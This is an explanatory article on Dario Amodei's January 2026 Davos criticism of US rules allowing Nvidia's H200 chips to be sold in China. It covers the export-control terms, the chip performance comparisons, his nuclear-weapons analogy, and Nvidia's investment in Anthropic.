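# Dario Amodei's criticism of Nvidia's China chip sales at Davos in January 2026

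## The two companies, the H200 chip and the export rule of January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised a new US policy that allows the chipmaker Nvidia to sell one of its stronger AI processors, the H200, to customers in China. Speaking at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he likened the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips and had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company. The two firms had already argued publicly over export policy in 2025.

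Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Anthropic trains large language models called Claude and sells access to them. Individuals pay by subscription, and businesses pay mostly by the amount of text their software sends and receives. Computing power, or compute, is among the company's largest needs.

Nvidia sells the hardware that provides much of the industry's compute. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a processor first used for video games and now used for most AI training. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and still runs it. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put Nvidia's share of datacenter GPU sales at over 90 percent. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, gave its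 market value as $4.5 trillion. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them.

A GPU performs many multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of what a language model's software does. Developers use GPUs first for training, when they adjust a model's billions of parameters using an enormous body of text, and then for inference, when the finished model answers its users. One chip is far too slow for either job at commercial scale, so developers wire thousands together. In June 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s at its Colossus computing site, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that warned against the sales. Developers still need chips after training ends, because serving more users,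 reasoning longer about each question and experimenting on the next model all take compute.

A developer with weaker chips can often reach the same total computing power by buying more of them, at a higher cost in hardware, networking and electricity. The argument over China is therefore about both how many chips Nvidia may sell and how good they are. Anthropic depends less on Nvidia than some of its rivals do. IFP noted that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and it also uses Google's TPUs, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta relied on Nvidia.

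### How US chip controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of these goods and decides which destinations require a licence. The law also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content, so a chip made in Taiwan can still be subject to the controls.

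An exporter's chances of approval depend on the review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse an application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts and may still refuse it.

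To sort chips by strength, BIS uses a measure with the name total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo et al. give the formula as twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. One multiply-accumulate counts as two ordinary operations, so the formula reduces to something simpler:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

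Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying speed by bit length offsets that gain. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. It ignores "sparsity", a shortcut that lets manufacturers advertise double the speed on data with many zeros.

The first such controls came in October 2022, when BIS required licences for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the link between chips and offered China the A800 and H800 instead. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to stay within the new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the later measures: curbs on advanced memory in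 December 2024, a worldwide licensing scheme (the AI Diffusion Rule) in January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped in May, and, also in 2025, a restriction on the H20 that the administration then reversed in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. At the start of December 2025, licence applications for the H200 still faced a presumption of denial.

### The H200 measured against the H20 and the B300

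Published specifications are enough to calculate how much more powerful the H200 is than the H20. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to both IFP and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which BIS's lower tier of controls would have caught a chip of its size.

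For the H200, Nvidia's product page advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That number includes sparsity, so the figure that counts is half of it, 1,979, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Bernstein Research arrived at the same total, as Cao reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Dividing 15,832 by 2,368 gives 6.7. By the US government's own measure, then, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy with a licence. (IFP's "almost 6x" is a little low on its own numbers.)

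The H200's advantage over the H20 is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, than in processing speed. The H200's bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, 20% more than the H20's 4.0. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth more often limits inference. The H200 was therefore a very large improvement for a Chinese company that wanted to train models but, on bandwidth at least, a modest one for a company that wanted to run them.

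The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, was on sale by January 2026, and its strongest chip was the B300. The B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot, and it performs up to 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 56,000. That is 3.54 times the H200's TPP, a ratio Del Sozzo et al. also found.

This ratio probably overstates the newer chip's advantage. In December 2025 IFP reported that leading developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic to speed up the training of large models. At 8 bits the B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, about 2.3 times the H200's rate. The B300 also costs more. Allowing for price, IFP estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American training cluster for around 50 percent more money.

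The table compares the three chips and lists the ceilings that BIS set in January 2026. The chip figures come from Nvidia, Wccftech, Del Sozzo et al. and IFP.

| | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | 4,500 | 56,000 | 270 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | none | under 21,000 | none | under 6.5 TB/s |

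Chinese buyers had no domestic chip as good as the H200. According to IFP, the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei had no plans for a chip equal to it before the last quarter of 2027.

### Trump's decision and the 25 percent payment

President Donald Trump announced the change on social media on 8 December 2025, after Semafor broke the news (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and Trump wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America" (TRT World, *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China*, 2025). He said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had responded positively. The permission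 did not cover Blackwell chips or the coming Rubin generation. Boak reported that Nvidia applauded the decision and said Commerce Department vetting of commercial customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and security priorities.

The administration charges the 25 percent as an import tariff because the 2018 export control law forbids fees in connection with licence applications and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the new rule requires a US laboratory to test them before they go to China. The tariff falls due when they enter the United States for the test. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026, with exemptions for most or all chips that stay in the United States. The Congressional Research Service considered it debatable whether the arrangement complies with either prohibition. It also noted that chipmakers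 have little reason to sue over the tariff, since they might lose the licences if they won.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The licensing half of the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026, five days before Amodei spoke. It moves certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on the US market when the rule came out. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. The rule also lists AMD's competing MI325X as eligible.

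The easing covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. Shipments sent directly to China from another country, and sales to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China, remain under a presumption of denial.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for US users. The rule also caps volume. Its introduction says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the shipments of that product to customers for use in the United States. The regulation itself sets the cap in total TPP rather than units, which comes to the same thing for a single model of chip. US shipments are counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a hypothetical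 600,000 H200s to US customers by then, it could export up to 300,000. Because the cap is based on years of past American purchases, it can be high even if US customers have largely moved on to Blackwell.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. Every shipment needs this review, but the laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip.

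The customer checks cover who will use the chips, including remotely. Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. They must also describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

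Much of this depends on the exporter's word, which in turn depends on what a Chinese customer tells the exporter. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, but the rule sets no schedule for inspecting Chinese data centres. Testing a chip in America can establish how fast it is, but it is much harder to verify who uses it two years later. But BIS keeps full discretion to refuse, and the conditions were more than a formality for Nvidia. An enforcement official told Congress that the company had sold no H200s to China as of 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

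Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a bureau press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". IFP had reached a different view in December. It estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The last two figures assume no limit on quantity, so the lower one describes a more permissive policy than BIS adopted.

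Del Sozzo et al. doubt that controls can preserve such a lead for long. They cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals during the industrial revolution, and argue that restrictions give China a strong reason to develop its own chips. But they put Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect that share to fall to 2.2 percent by 2027. They also accept that access to the H200 could help China build and deploy large, cutting-edge models in the meantime.

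## What Amodei said at Davos on 20 January 2026

Amodei discussed the chip sales twice on 20 January. The remarks that made headlines came from a 25-minute interview with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief. Amodei explained his reasoning more fully on a panel with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. A photo caption in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026) gives the same date for the panel.

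### The interview with John Micklethwait

Before the conversation turned to chips, Amodei was asked whether China had fallen behind in AI. He replied that Chinese models had never really caught up, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), a summary of the interview. A year earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with R1, a cheaply built model whose test scores rivaled those of the best American models. Amodei said DeepSeek had tuned its models to a "finite list of benchmarks". He said Anthropic competed against Google and OpenAI for business contracts and had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model.

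Amodei attributed the gap to the embargo on chips. He said the Chinese companies' own chief executives "say it's the embargo on chips that's holding us back", according to the transcription in Rude Vulture's *Dario Amodei Slams Trump-Era Policy Letting Nvidia Sell High-Speed Chips to China*. Yet the administration, he said, now meant to send them chips only one generation old. Amodei said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted his conclusion: "It would be a big mistake to ship these chips."

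Amodei then spoke of the "incredible national security implications" of building models that are "essentially cognition". He said the industry was heading towards "a country of geniuses in the data center". PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* quotes him hesitating over its population: "100,000, 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner". He said one country or another would control it. "So I think this is crazy," he said, calling the policy "a bit like, I don't know, like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

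Outlets disagree about how that sentence ended. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'* (2026) has "bragging, oh yeah, Boeing made the case". Rude Vulture transcribed the ending as "Oh, yeah, but we made that", and PC Gamer ended the quotation at "bragging". Many readers saw a version, printed in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) for example, that has "bragging that" in square brackets before "Boeing made the casings". TechRadar printed the same wording without the brackets, as if those were Amodei's exact words.

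The brackets did not change his meaning, because "bragging" was his own word and an editor turned his imitation of a boastful official into an ordinary clause. The Boeing reference is also well supported. He repeated it on the panel, where the World Economic Forum's automatic transcript has "these cases were made by Boeing". In an essay published soon afterwards, which Finviz quotes, he specified "missile casings". The International Business Times UK version is probably the closest to what he said aloud.

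Micklethwait then asked whether David Sacks, a Trump adviser, was "basically arming the Chinese". Amodei declined to refer to "any particular people" and said only that the policy was not well advised. International Business Times UK omitted the question and ran this refusal straight after the Boeing remark, which makes the quotation hard to follow. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei said he agreed with the administration on several points, including energy, data-centre construction and most of its AI action plan. He named two disagreements, over chip exports to China and over the administration's support for moratoria on state AI laws.

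### Whether he named Nvidia, and whose chief executives he quoted

In the published quotations from his Bloomberg interview, Amodei never says "Nvidia". He talks about "these chips" and "this particular policy". Journalists supplied the company's name, and several outlets reported his remarks as an attack on Nvidia. Semafor wrote in *Anthropic* (2026) that he had called the move by Nvidia and the Trump administration "crazy", and Storyboard18's headline, *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos*, also names both.

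Amodei named Nvidia once on the panel, while describing the case for the sales. He said supporters of the policy wanted data centres around the world to have "Nvidia chips instead of Huawei chips". He then immediately asked whether America should sell nuclear weapons to North Korea "because that produces some profit for Boeing". Boeing clearly stands for Nvidia here. He criticised a government decision and, by implication, the business that would profit from it, but he did not accuse Nvidia of misconduct in either session.

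Some coverage also left unclear which chief executives Amodei meant. The news site TechCrunch quoted him as saying "the CEOs of these companies" blamed the embargo, and Katje (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Criticizes Investor Nvidia, Trump Administration For China Deal*, repeated the quotation without identifying the companies. In an article about Nvidia, readers could easily mistake them for chipmakers complaining about lost sales. Storyboard18 did attribute the complaint to leaders of the chip industry.

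Amodei meant the heads of Chinese AI companies. The question was about China's progress, the sentences before the quotation were about DeepSeek and its peers, and "holding them back" can only refer to those companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) inserted "[Chinese]" into the quotation for this reason, and International Business Times UK also took him to mean firms like DeepSeek. This matters to his argument because a Chinese developer's complaint about the embargo is evidence that it works, whereas a chipmaker's would show only that it costs chipmakers money.

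### The argument and its premises

Put in order, Amodei's case to Micklethwait runs as follows:

1. AI will soon amount to a country of geniuses in a data centre, under the control of one nation or another.
2. A shortage of chips is what holds China's AI companies back.
3. The United States is many years ahead in making chips, so China cannot soon make up the shortage itself.
4. The United States should therefore not sell China the chips, even ones a generation old.

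Amodei had used the "country of geniuses" image before. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk he gave the country 10 million inhabitants, so the number is an illustration rather than an estimate. The underlying claim is his forecast to Micklethwait that models might be smarter than people at almost everything within one or two years, and were "pretty likely" to be within five. Hassabis gave even odds by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported a clear contrast at Davos over how close current models were to human intelligence.

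The gap between those two forecasts matters less for export policy than it seems to, because developers keep chips for years. xAI still relied heavily on H100s in mid-2025, well over two years after Washington first restricted that model. H200s delivered to China in 2026 could still be working at the end of the decade, so Hassabis's forecast also leaves a substantial chance that they would be in use when such AI arrives. Only someone who expects such AI much later, or never, can disregard the first premise.

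The phrase "one country or another" is harder to defend. It is trivially true, since every data centre is in some country, but it supports a ban only if it means that whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. On the panel, Amodei described one way this could happen, in which models that are good at programming and AI research help to build a next generation that is better at both, and progress speeds up. He also said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast this loop would close, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as parts of it that AI may not be able to speed up. That qualification helps his case on exports, because if AI takes over the programming and much of the research, the supply of chips becomes a larger part of what limits each country.

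As evidence that chips are holding China back now, Amodei cited what Chinese executives had said. They have a motive to say it, since blaming an embargo for second place is more comfortable than blaming their own engineers. But it is also awkward to admit, because it gives Washington evidence that the policy is working. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, one of China's leading model developers, put the chance of overtaking the United States at under 20 percent and cited computing power, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In the same article, Hassabis attributed China's lack of scientific breakthroughs more to "mindset" than to hardware. A company can both lack the chips to train and serve the largest models and be slow to come up with new ideas, and more H200s would fix only the first problem.

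Amodei's claim about chipmaking is well supported, but the "we" who hold the lead are America and its partners together, because Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Nvidia launched the H200 more than two years before Amodei spoke. IFP's date of late 2027 for a Huawei equivalent puts Huawei nearly four years behind on this one product, and Nvidia will have newer chips by then.

Brussels Report quotes a Bloomberg account in which White House officials judged that Huawei could compete with Nvidia much more closely than Washington had acknowledged. They based this on the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links many Ascend chips together. Such a system can be competitive even if each chip is years behind, because it uses more of them. But Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Huawei's production capacity is a small fraction of Nvidia's, so the system's performance does not show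 that Huawei can make enough chips to supply a country.

Even if all this is right, America should sell nothing only if the chips would help Chinese AI more than refusing to sell them would help the Chinese chip industry. Amodei gave Micklethwait no estimate of either effect. IFP's estimates suggest that the first is large, since unrestricted H200 sales would have removed most of America's advantage in new computing power for 2026. The second would take longer to appear, since Huawei cannot build factories in a year.

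The argument therefore depends more on the timing forecast than on the nuclear comparison. Someone who expects the decisive period to fall before about 2030 should care most about the chips China would otherwise lack in those years, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about giving Huawei a protected home market. The January rule took a middle course by limiting volume and screening customers, but in the reported exchanges Amodei objected to the sales themselves and did not discuss those limits.

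### A lead of years in chips and of months in models

Amodei's "many years" referred to chips. Many people at Davos were discussing a different gap, the one between the two countries' AI models, which Hassabis thought was small. In an interview at Bloomberg's Davos venue, also on 20 January, he said the Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind" the frontier, not one or two years. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) reports that he considered ByteDance, TikTok's owner, the most capable of them. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) also reported his estimate as a matter of months.

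Hassabis added the qualification that DeepSeek had exaggerated some of its claims about how little computing power it used, because it had relied on Western models and trained on their outputs. He also said that no Chinese company had yet shown it could "innovate beyond the frontier".

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Chinese models never really caught up, and his evidence for it was weak. Anthropic's record of winning contracts against Chinese competitors measures what its customers will buy. A Western bank may refuse a Chinese supplier for legal or security reasons, however good the model is, and a business that runs a free Chinese model on its own machines may never invite Anthropic to bid. Amodei's point about benchmarks is better, since developers can train towards a known test, but it does not show how large the real gap is. Hassabis's figure is also one executive's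 judgement, though he had no obvious reason to flatter his Chinese rivals.

If Hassabis was right, a lead of several years in chips was producing a lead of about six months in models. One possible explanation is that chips matter less than Amodei believes. Another, suggested by Hassabis's own account, is that a company can copy a known method, or train on a stronger model's answers, with far less computing power than the original work took. In that case, the chip shortage would not stop China from staying close behind, but it would make it hard for China to take the lead or to serve advanced models to very large numbers of users. That benefit is narrower than the one Amodei claimed for the embargo, but still considerable if the leader's advantage compounds.

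### The panel with Hassabis

Amodei spoke on a panel called "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The moderator, *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, told Amodei that the administration was doing the opposite of what he had recommended. He replied that his recommendations had not changed, and that withholding chips was one of the biggest steps available to "make sure that we have the time to handle this".

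Amodei had taken the same position at Davos a year earlier, when he urged Washington to keep its restrictions and warned of "1984 scenarios, or worse", according to SiliconANGLE. Testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December, Chhabra (2025) told senators that if they took away one point, it should be the importance of access to advanced AI chips. Chhabra also criticized the Biden administration for moving too slowly to protect America's lead.

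On the panel, Amodei also discussed slowing down AI development. He said he would prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years to his own of one or two, because society would have longer to prepare. Minton Beddoes answered: "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology "at a similar pace" and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He argued that without American chips, China would drop out of the race, leaving "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was confident the two of them could settle.

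Amodei defended the embargo to Micklethwait as a way to keep a powerful technology out of an authoritarian state's hands. Here he argued instead that it would give American companies room to be careful. About a week later, according to Finviz, he told Axios that cutting off the supply chain would provide "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

The argument for buying time requires a very effective embargo. To move from Amodei's forecast to Hassabis's, American developers would have to delay the most powerful systems until 2031 at the earliest. If China's models are six months behind, that lead would cover only a small part of the delay, and the chip shortage would have to hold China back for the rest, about five years. Huawei's low production makes this conceivable, but the company plans to have a chip of H200 quality in late 2027, well within that period. Amodei's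 phrase "a similar pace" is also hard to reconcile with his claim, the same day, that Chinese models had never caught up. He may have meant that China was behind but moving just as fast. Even then, its lag would already give American companies some room to slow down.

Amodei and Hassabis also could not settle the pace of AI development between themselves, because OpenAI, xAI and Meta were building advanced models too, and an embargo on China gives none of them a reason to wait. Hassabis agreed that a slightly slower pace might be good, but he wanted to achieve it through coordination, with international minimum safety standards. He did not address chip sales in his reply on geopolitics. Amodei had a fair point that such agreements are hard to enforce between rival governments, but his own plan would still need an enforceable agreement among American companies.

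Minton Beddoes also asked about the administration's main strategic argument, that selling chips ties China to American supply chains. Amodei said that would make sense for a product like telecoms equipment, where it matters whose technology the world adopts, but that AI was too significant for that reasoning. He did not dispute that exports might spread American technology, but he argued that this benefit did not justify the sales, and he referred to North Korea and Boeing to explain why.

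### What the nuclear comparison asserts

On the panel, Amodei said the analogy "should just make clear how I see this trade-off", so the Boeing half is essential to it. He was comparing two bargains, each of which gives a dangerous capability to a rival state in return for some corporate profit and a feeling that America is "winning". He was arguing that in both cases the harm so far outweighs the gain that the gain should not count. Headlines that mentioned North Korea but left out Boeing reduced the analogy to the cruder claim that a chip is like a bomb.

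Even in its full form, the comparison ignores the chips' civilian uses. A nuclear warhead has no civilian market, but the same H200s can help to design medicines, answer customers' questions or plan a military campaign. On the panel, Hassabis called AI "a dual purpose technology". The January rule depends on separating civilian from military use, since it tries to allow sales to commercial buyers and block sales to military ones. Enrichment equipment would be a closer nuclear parallel than a finished weapon, because it can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and governments restrict and inspect it for that reason.

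Amodei could reply that dual use makes chips more dangerous to sell. If one general model can do both a company's accounts and an army's planning, a government can take over a civilian customer's data centre for military use. This is a serious argument for strict controls, but the sales would still have a real benefit to civilians, which the comparison treats as almost nothing.

Another weakness is that China can buy Huawei's processors, so an American refusal leaves it with fewer and worse chips, but not with none. North Korea is an awkward example because it developed nuclear weapons itself, first testing one in 2006 despite years of foreign pressure to stop. Opponents of the embargo could argue from this that a determined state will eventually build what others refuse to sell it. Amodei could answer that North Korea's success doesn't mean America should have supplied the bombs.

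The comparison is weakest on quantity. A single warhead can destroy a city, while a single H200 makes no difference to the balance of power. The danger Amodei described comes from tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together, and a buyer needs time to install them and train models on them. The US government can therefore limit the number sold, watch what happens and stop issuing licences, an approach that would be absurd for warheads. But it cannot recall chips already delivered, and a model trained on them can still be copied after they wear out. A cap protects the United States only if officials set it low enough and respond to signs of danger before too many chips have been delivered.

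## The November 2025 deal that made Nvidia an investor in Anthropic

Nine weeks before Amodei spoke at Davos, on 18 November 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with Nvidia and Microsoft. The two larger companies promised to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to rent a great deal of computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic (2025) set out the terms in an announcement that NVIDIA and Microsoft also published:

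- Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
- Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
- Anthropic would also contract for up to one gigawatt of further capacity, starting with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.
- Engineers at Nvidia and Anthropic would tune Claude to run well on Nvidia's chips, and tune future Nvidia chips to run Claude.
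- Microsoft would sell access to Claude to its business customers and keep Claude in its Copilot products.

A gigawatt of electrical power is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip draws around 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips, more than twice as many as xAI had at Colossus in mid-2025.

### What was binding, and what Nvidia had paid by 20 January

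The $30 billion was the firmest of these figures because the companies did not qualify it with "up to," though they did not announce how many years Anthropic had to spend it. The investments and the gigawatt were maximums with no stated minimum.

Nvidia said in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to US regulators, that it had entered into an agreement to invest in Anthropic, "subject to certain closing conditions". It gave no assurance that it would complete the investment. The agreement was still firmer than Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI at the time, which the company described as a letter of intent.

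It is harder to establish how much cash had changed hands when Amodei spoke. Nvidia's financial year ended five days later, on 25 January. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report, puts that year's investments in private companies and infrastructure funds at $17.5 billion. The recipients included AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products, but the total does not show how much, if any, went to Anthropic.

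For the first nine months of that year, Nvidia had reported buying only $4.7 billion of shares in private companies. The difference, about $12.8 billion, would cover the whole Anthropic commitment. But the two totals may not count exactly the same things, and Nvidia was investing in other companies too. Anthropic also counted part of the $15 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft towards a funding round in February 2026, which suggests that some of it was still to come. On 20 January Nvidia was committed to investing in Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it was already a shareholder.

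### Where the money goes

Some of Nvidia's money can return to Nvidia, because Microsoft, which Anthropic pays for computing, buys Nvidia's chips. If both investors pay the maximum, the money moves as follows:

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic $10 billion for shares, and Microsoft pays $5 billion.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion for the use of Azure. The two investments cover at most half of this, so at least $15 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.
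3. Microsoft spends part of the $30 billion on buildings, electricity and Nvidia systems. In practice it buys the chips first and recovers the cost from Anthropic over time.
4. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue and keeps its shares in Anthropic.

The companies did not announce how much of the Azure bill would go to Nvidia. In the quarter before the deal, Nvidia's gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of the products) was 73.4 percent of revenue. At that margin, Nvidia would need extra sales of 10 ÷ 0.734 = $13.6 billion to earn back its $10 billion while keeping the shares. That is about 45 percent of what Anthropic had promised Microsoft, a plausible share because chips are usually the largest single cost of an AI data centre.

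This calculation assumes that Nvidia would not otherwise have sold those chips, which is doubtful. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned the shortage of GPUs, and Huang agreed that Nvidia had one. During a shortage, a chip that Anthropic does not use goes to another buyer. The investment would then add little to Nvidia's sales in the short run, and its main effect would be to get a leading AI company to build on Nvidia's chips instead of a rival's.

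### The charge of circular financing

The day after the announcement, Fortune (2025) cited the deal as an example of a "circular" business model that could overstate demand for AI. Investors were asking "Is this demand real?", according to Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group.

Sales are weaker evidence of demand when the seller supplied the customer's money. If the customer fails, the seller also loses both its investment and future sales. The arrangement can also make the seller's profits look better. Nvidia records its stakes in private companies at cost and revalues them when those companies sell similar shares at a new price, so it reports a gain if Anthropic raises money at a higher share price.

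Critics compare the deal to events in 1999 and 2000, when makers of telecoms equipment lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the equipment. *앤트로픽, 현금 2,127억 달러 확보해도 2030년까지 컴퓨팅 대금 절반 못 채운다* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, relays the comparison from the research firm Trefis. When the phone and internet companies collapsed, the equipment makers lost both the sales and the loans. Shares in Cisco, the best known of the suppliers, fell 89 percent from their March 2000 peak and took 21.4 years to recover, counting dividends.

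Trefis drew the comparison in November 2026, when Nvidia and other suppliers bought more Anthropic shares, but noted two differences that apply to the 2025 deal. Nvidia bought shares instead of making a loan, so Anthropic has nothing to repay, and Anthropic has large, fast-growing sales to its own customers.

In November 2025 Anthropic's sales were still small compared with what it had promised to spend. NVIDIA told analysts on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October, up from $1 billion in January. At October's rate, the Azure commitment alone was worth more than four years of sales. Sceptics had a fair point at the time, because Anthropic could pay only if it kept growing very quickly or raised much more money.

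Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue before the November 2026 listing was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to 송. At that pace, it takes in $30 billion in under six months. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-sale documents, that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Nvidia's $10 billion could hardly have created sales on this scale, so the fear that the demand was an illusion looks wrong in Anthropic's case.

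The cash balance makes Anthropic look a little more self-sufficient than it is, because one supplier accepts debt in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract with Broadcom, the chip company that works with Google on TPUs. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and takes up to $42 billion of the fees as interest-bearing notes. Broadcom is lending its customer the price of its own product, which is much closer to the telecoms loans than Nvidia's purchase of shares was.

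Anthropic's obligations have grown along with its sales. It owes $451.6 billion for computing by the end of 2030. According to the figures in 송, the cash it expected to have after its listing would cover about 47 percent of that. The situation still resembles the telecoms boom in that suppliers will get the rest only if Anthropic's customers keep paying or investors put in more.

### How much Anthropic depends on Nvidia

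TechCrunch wrote in its report on Amodei's Davos remarks that Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs behind Anthropic's models. This is defensible as a statement about GPUs in January 2026, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Nvidia supplies all of Anthropic's AI chips. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same work but are not GPUs. They give up some of a GPU's flexibility to concentrate on multiplication.

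Anthropic used both at the time. When it announced the deal with Nvidia and Microsoft, Anthropic also said that Amazon, which has a chip that competes with Nvidia's, "remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner".

In April 2026, Huang confirmed that much of Anthropic's work went to Nvidia's competitors. When Patel said that Claude was trained on TPUs and that Anthropic had just signed a contract with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts more, Huang replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and attributed all the growth in TPUs and Trainium to it. He was exaggerating, since Google also uses TPUs for its own Gemini models. But his only reason to overstate how much of Anthropic's work went to competitors was to argue that no other customer was following it.

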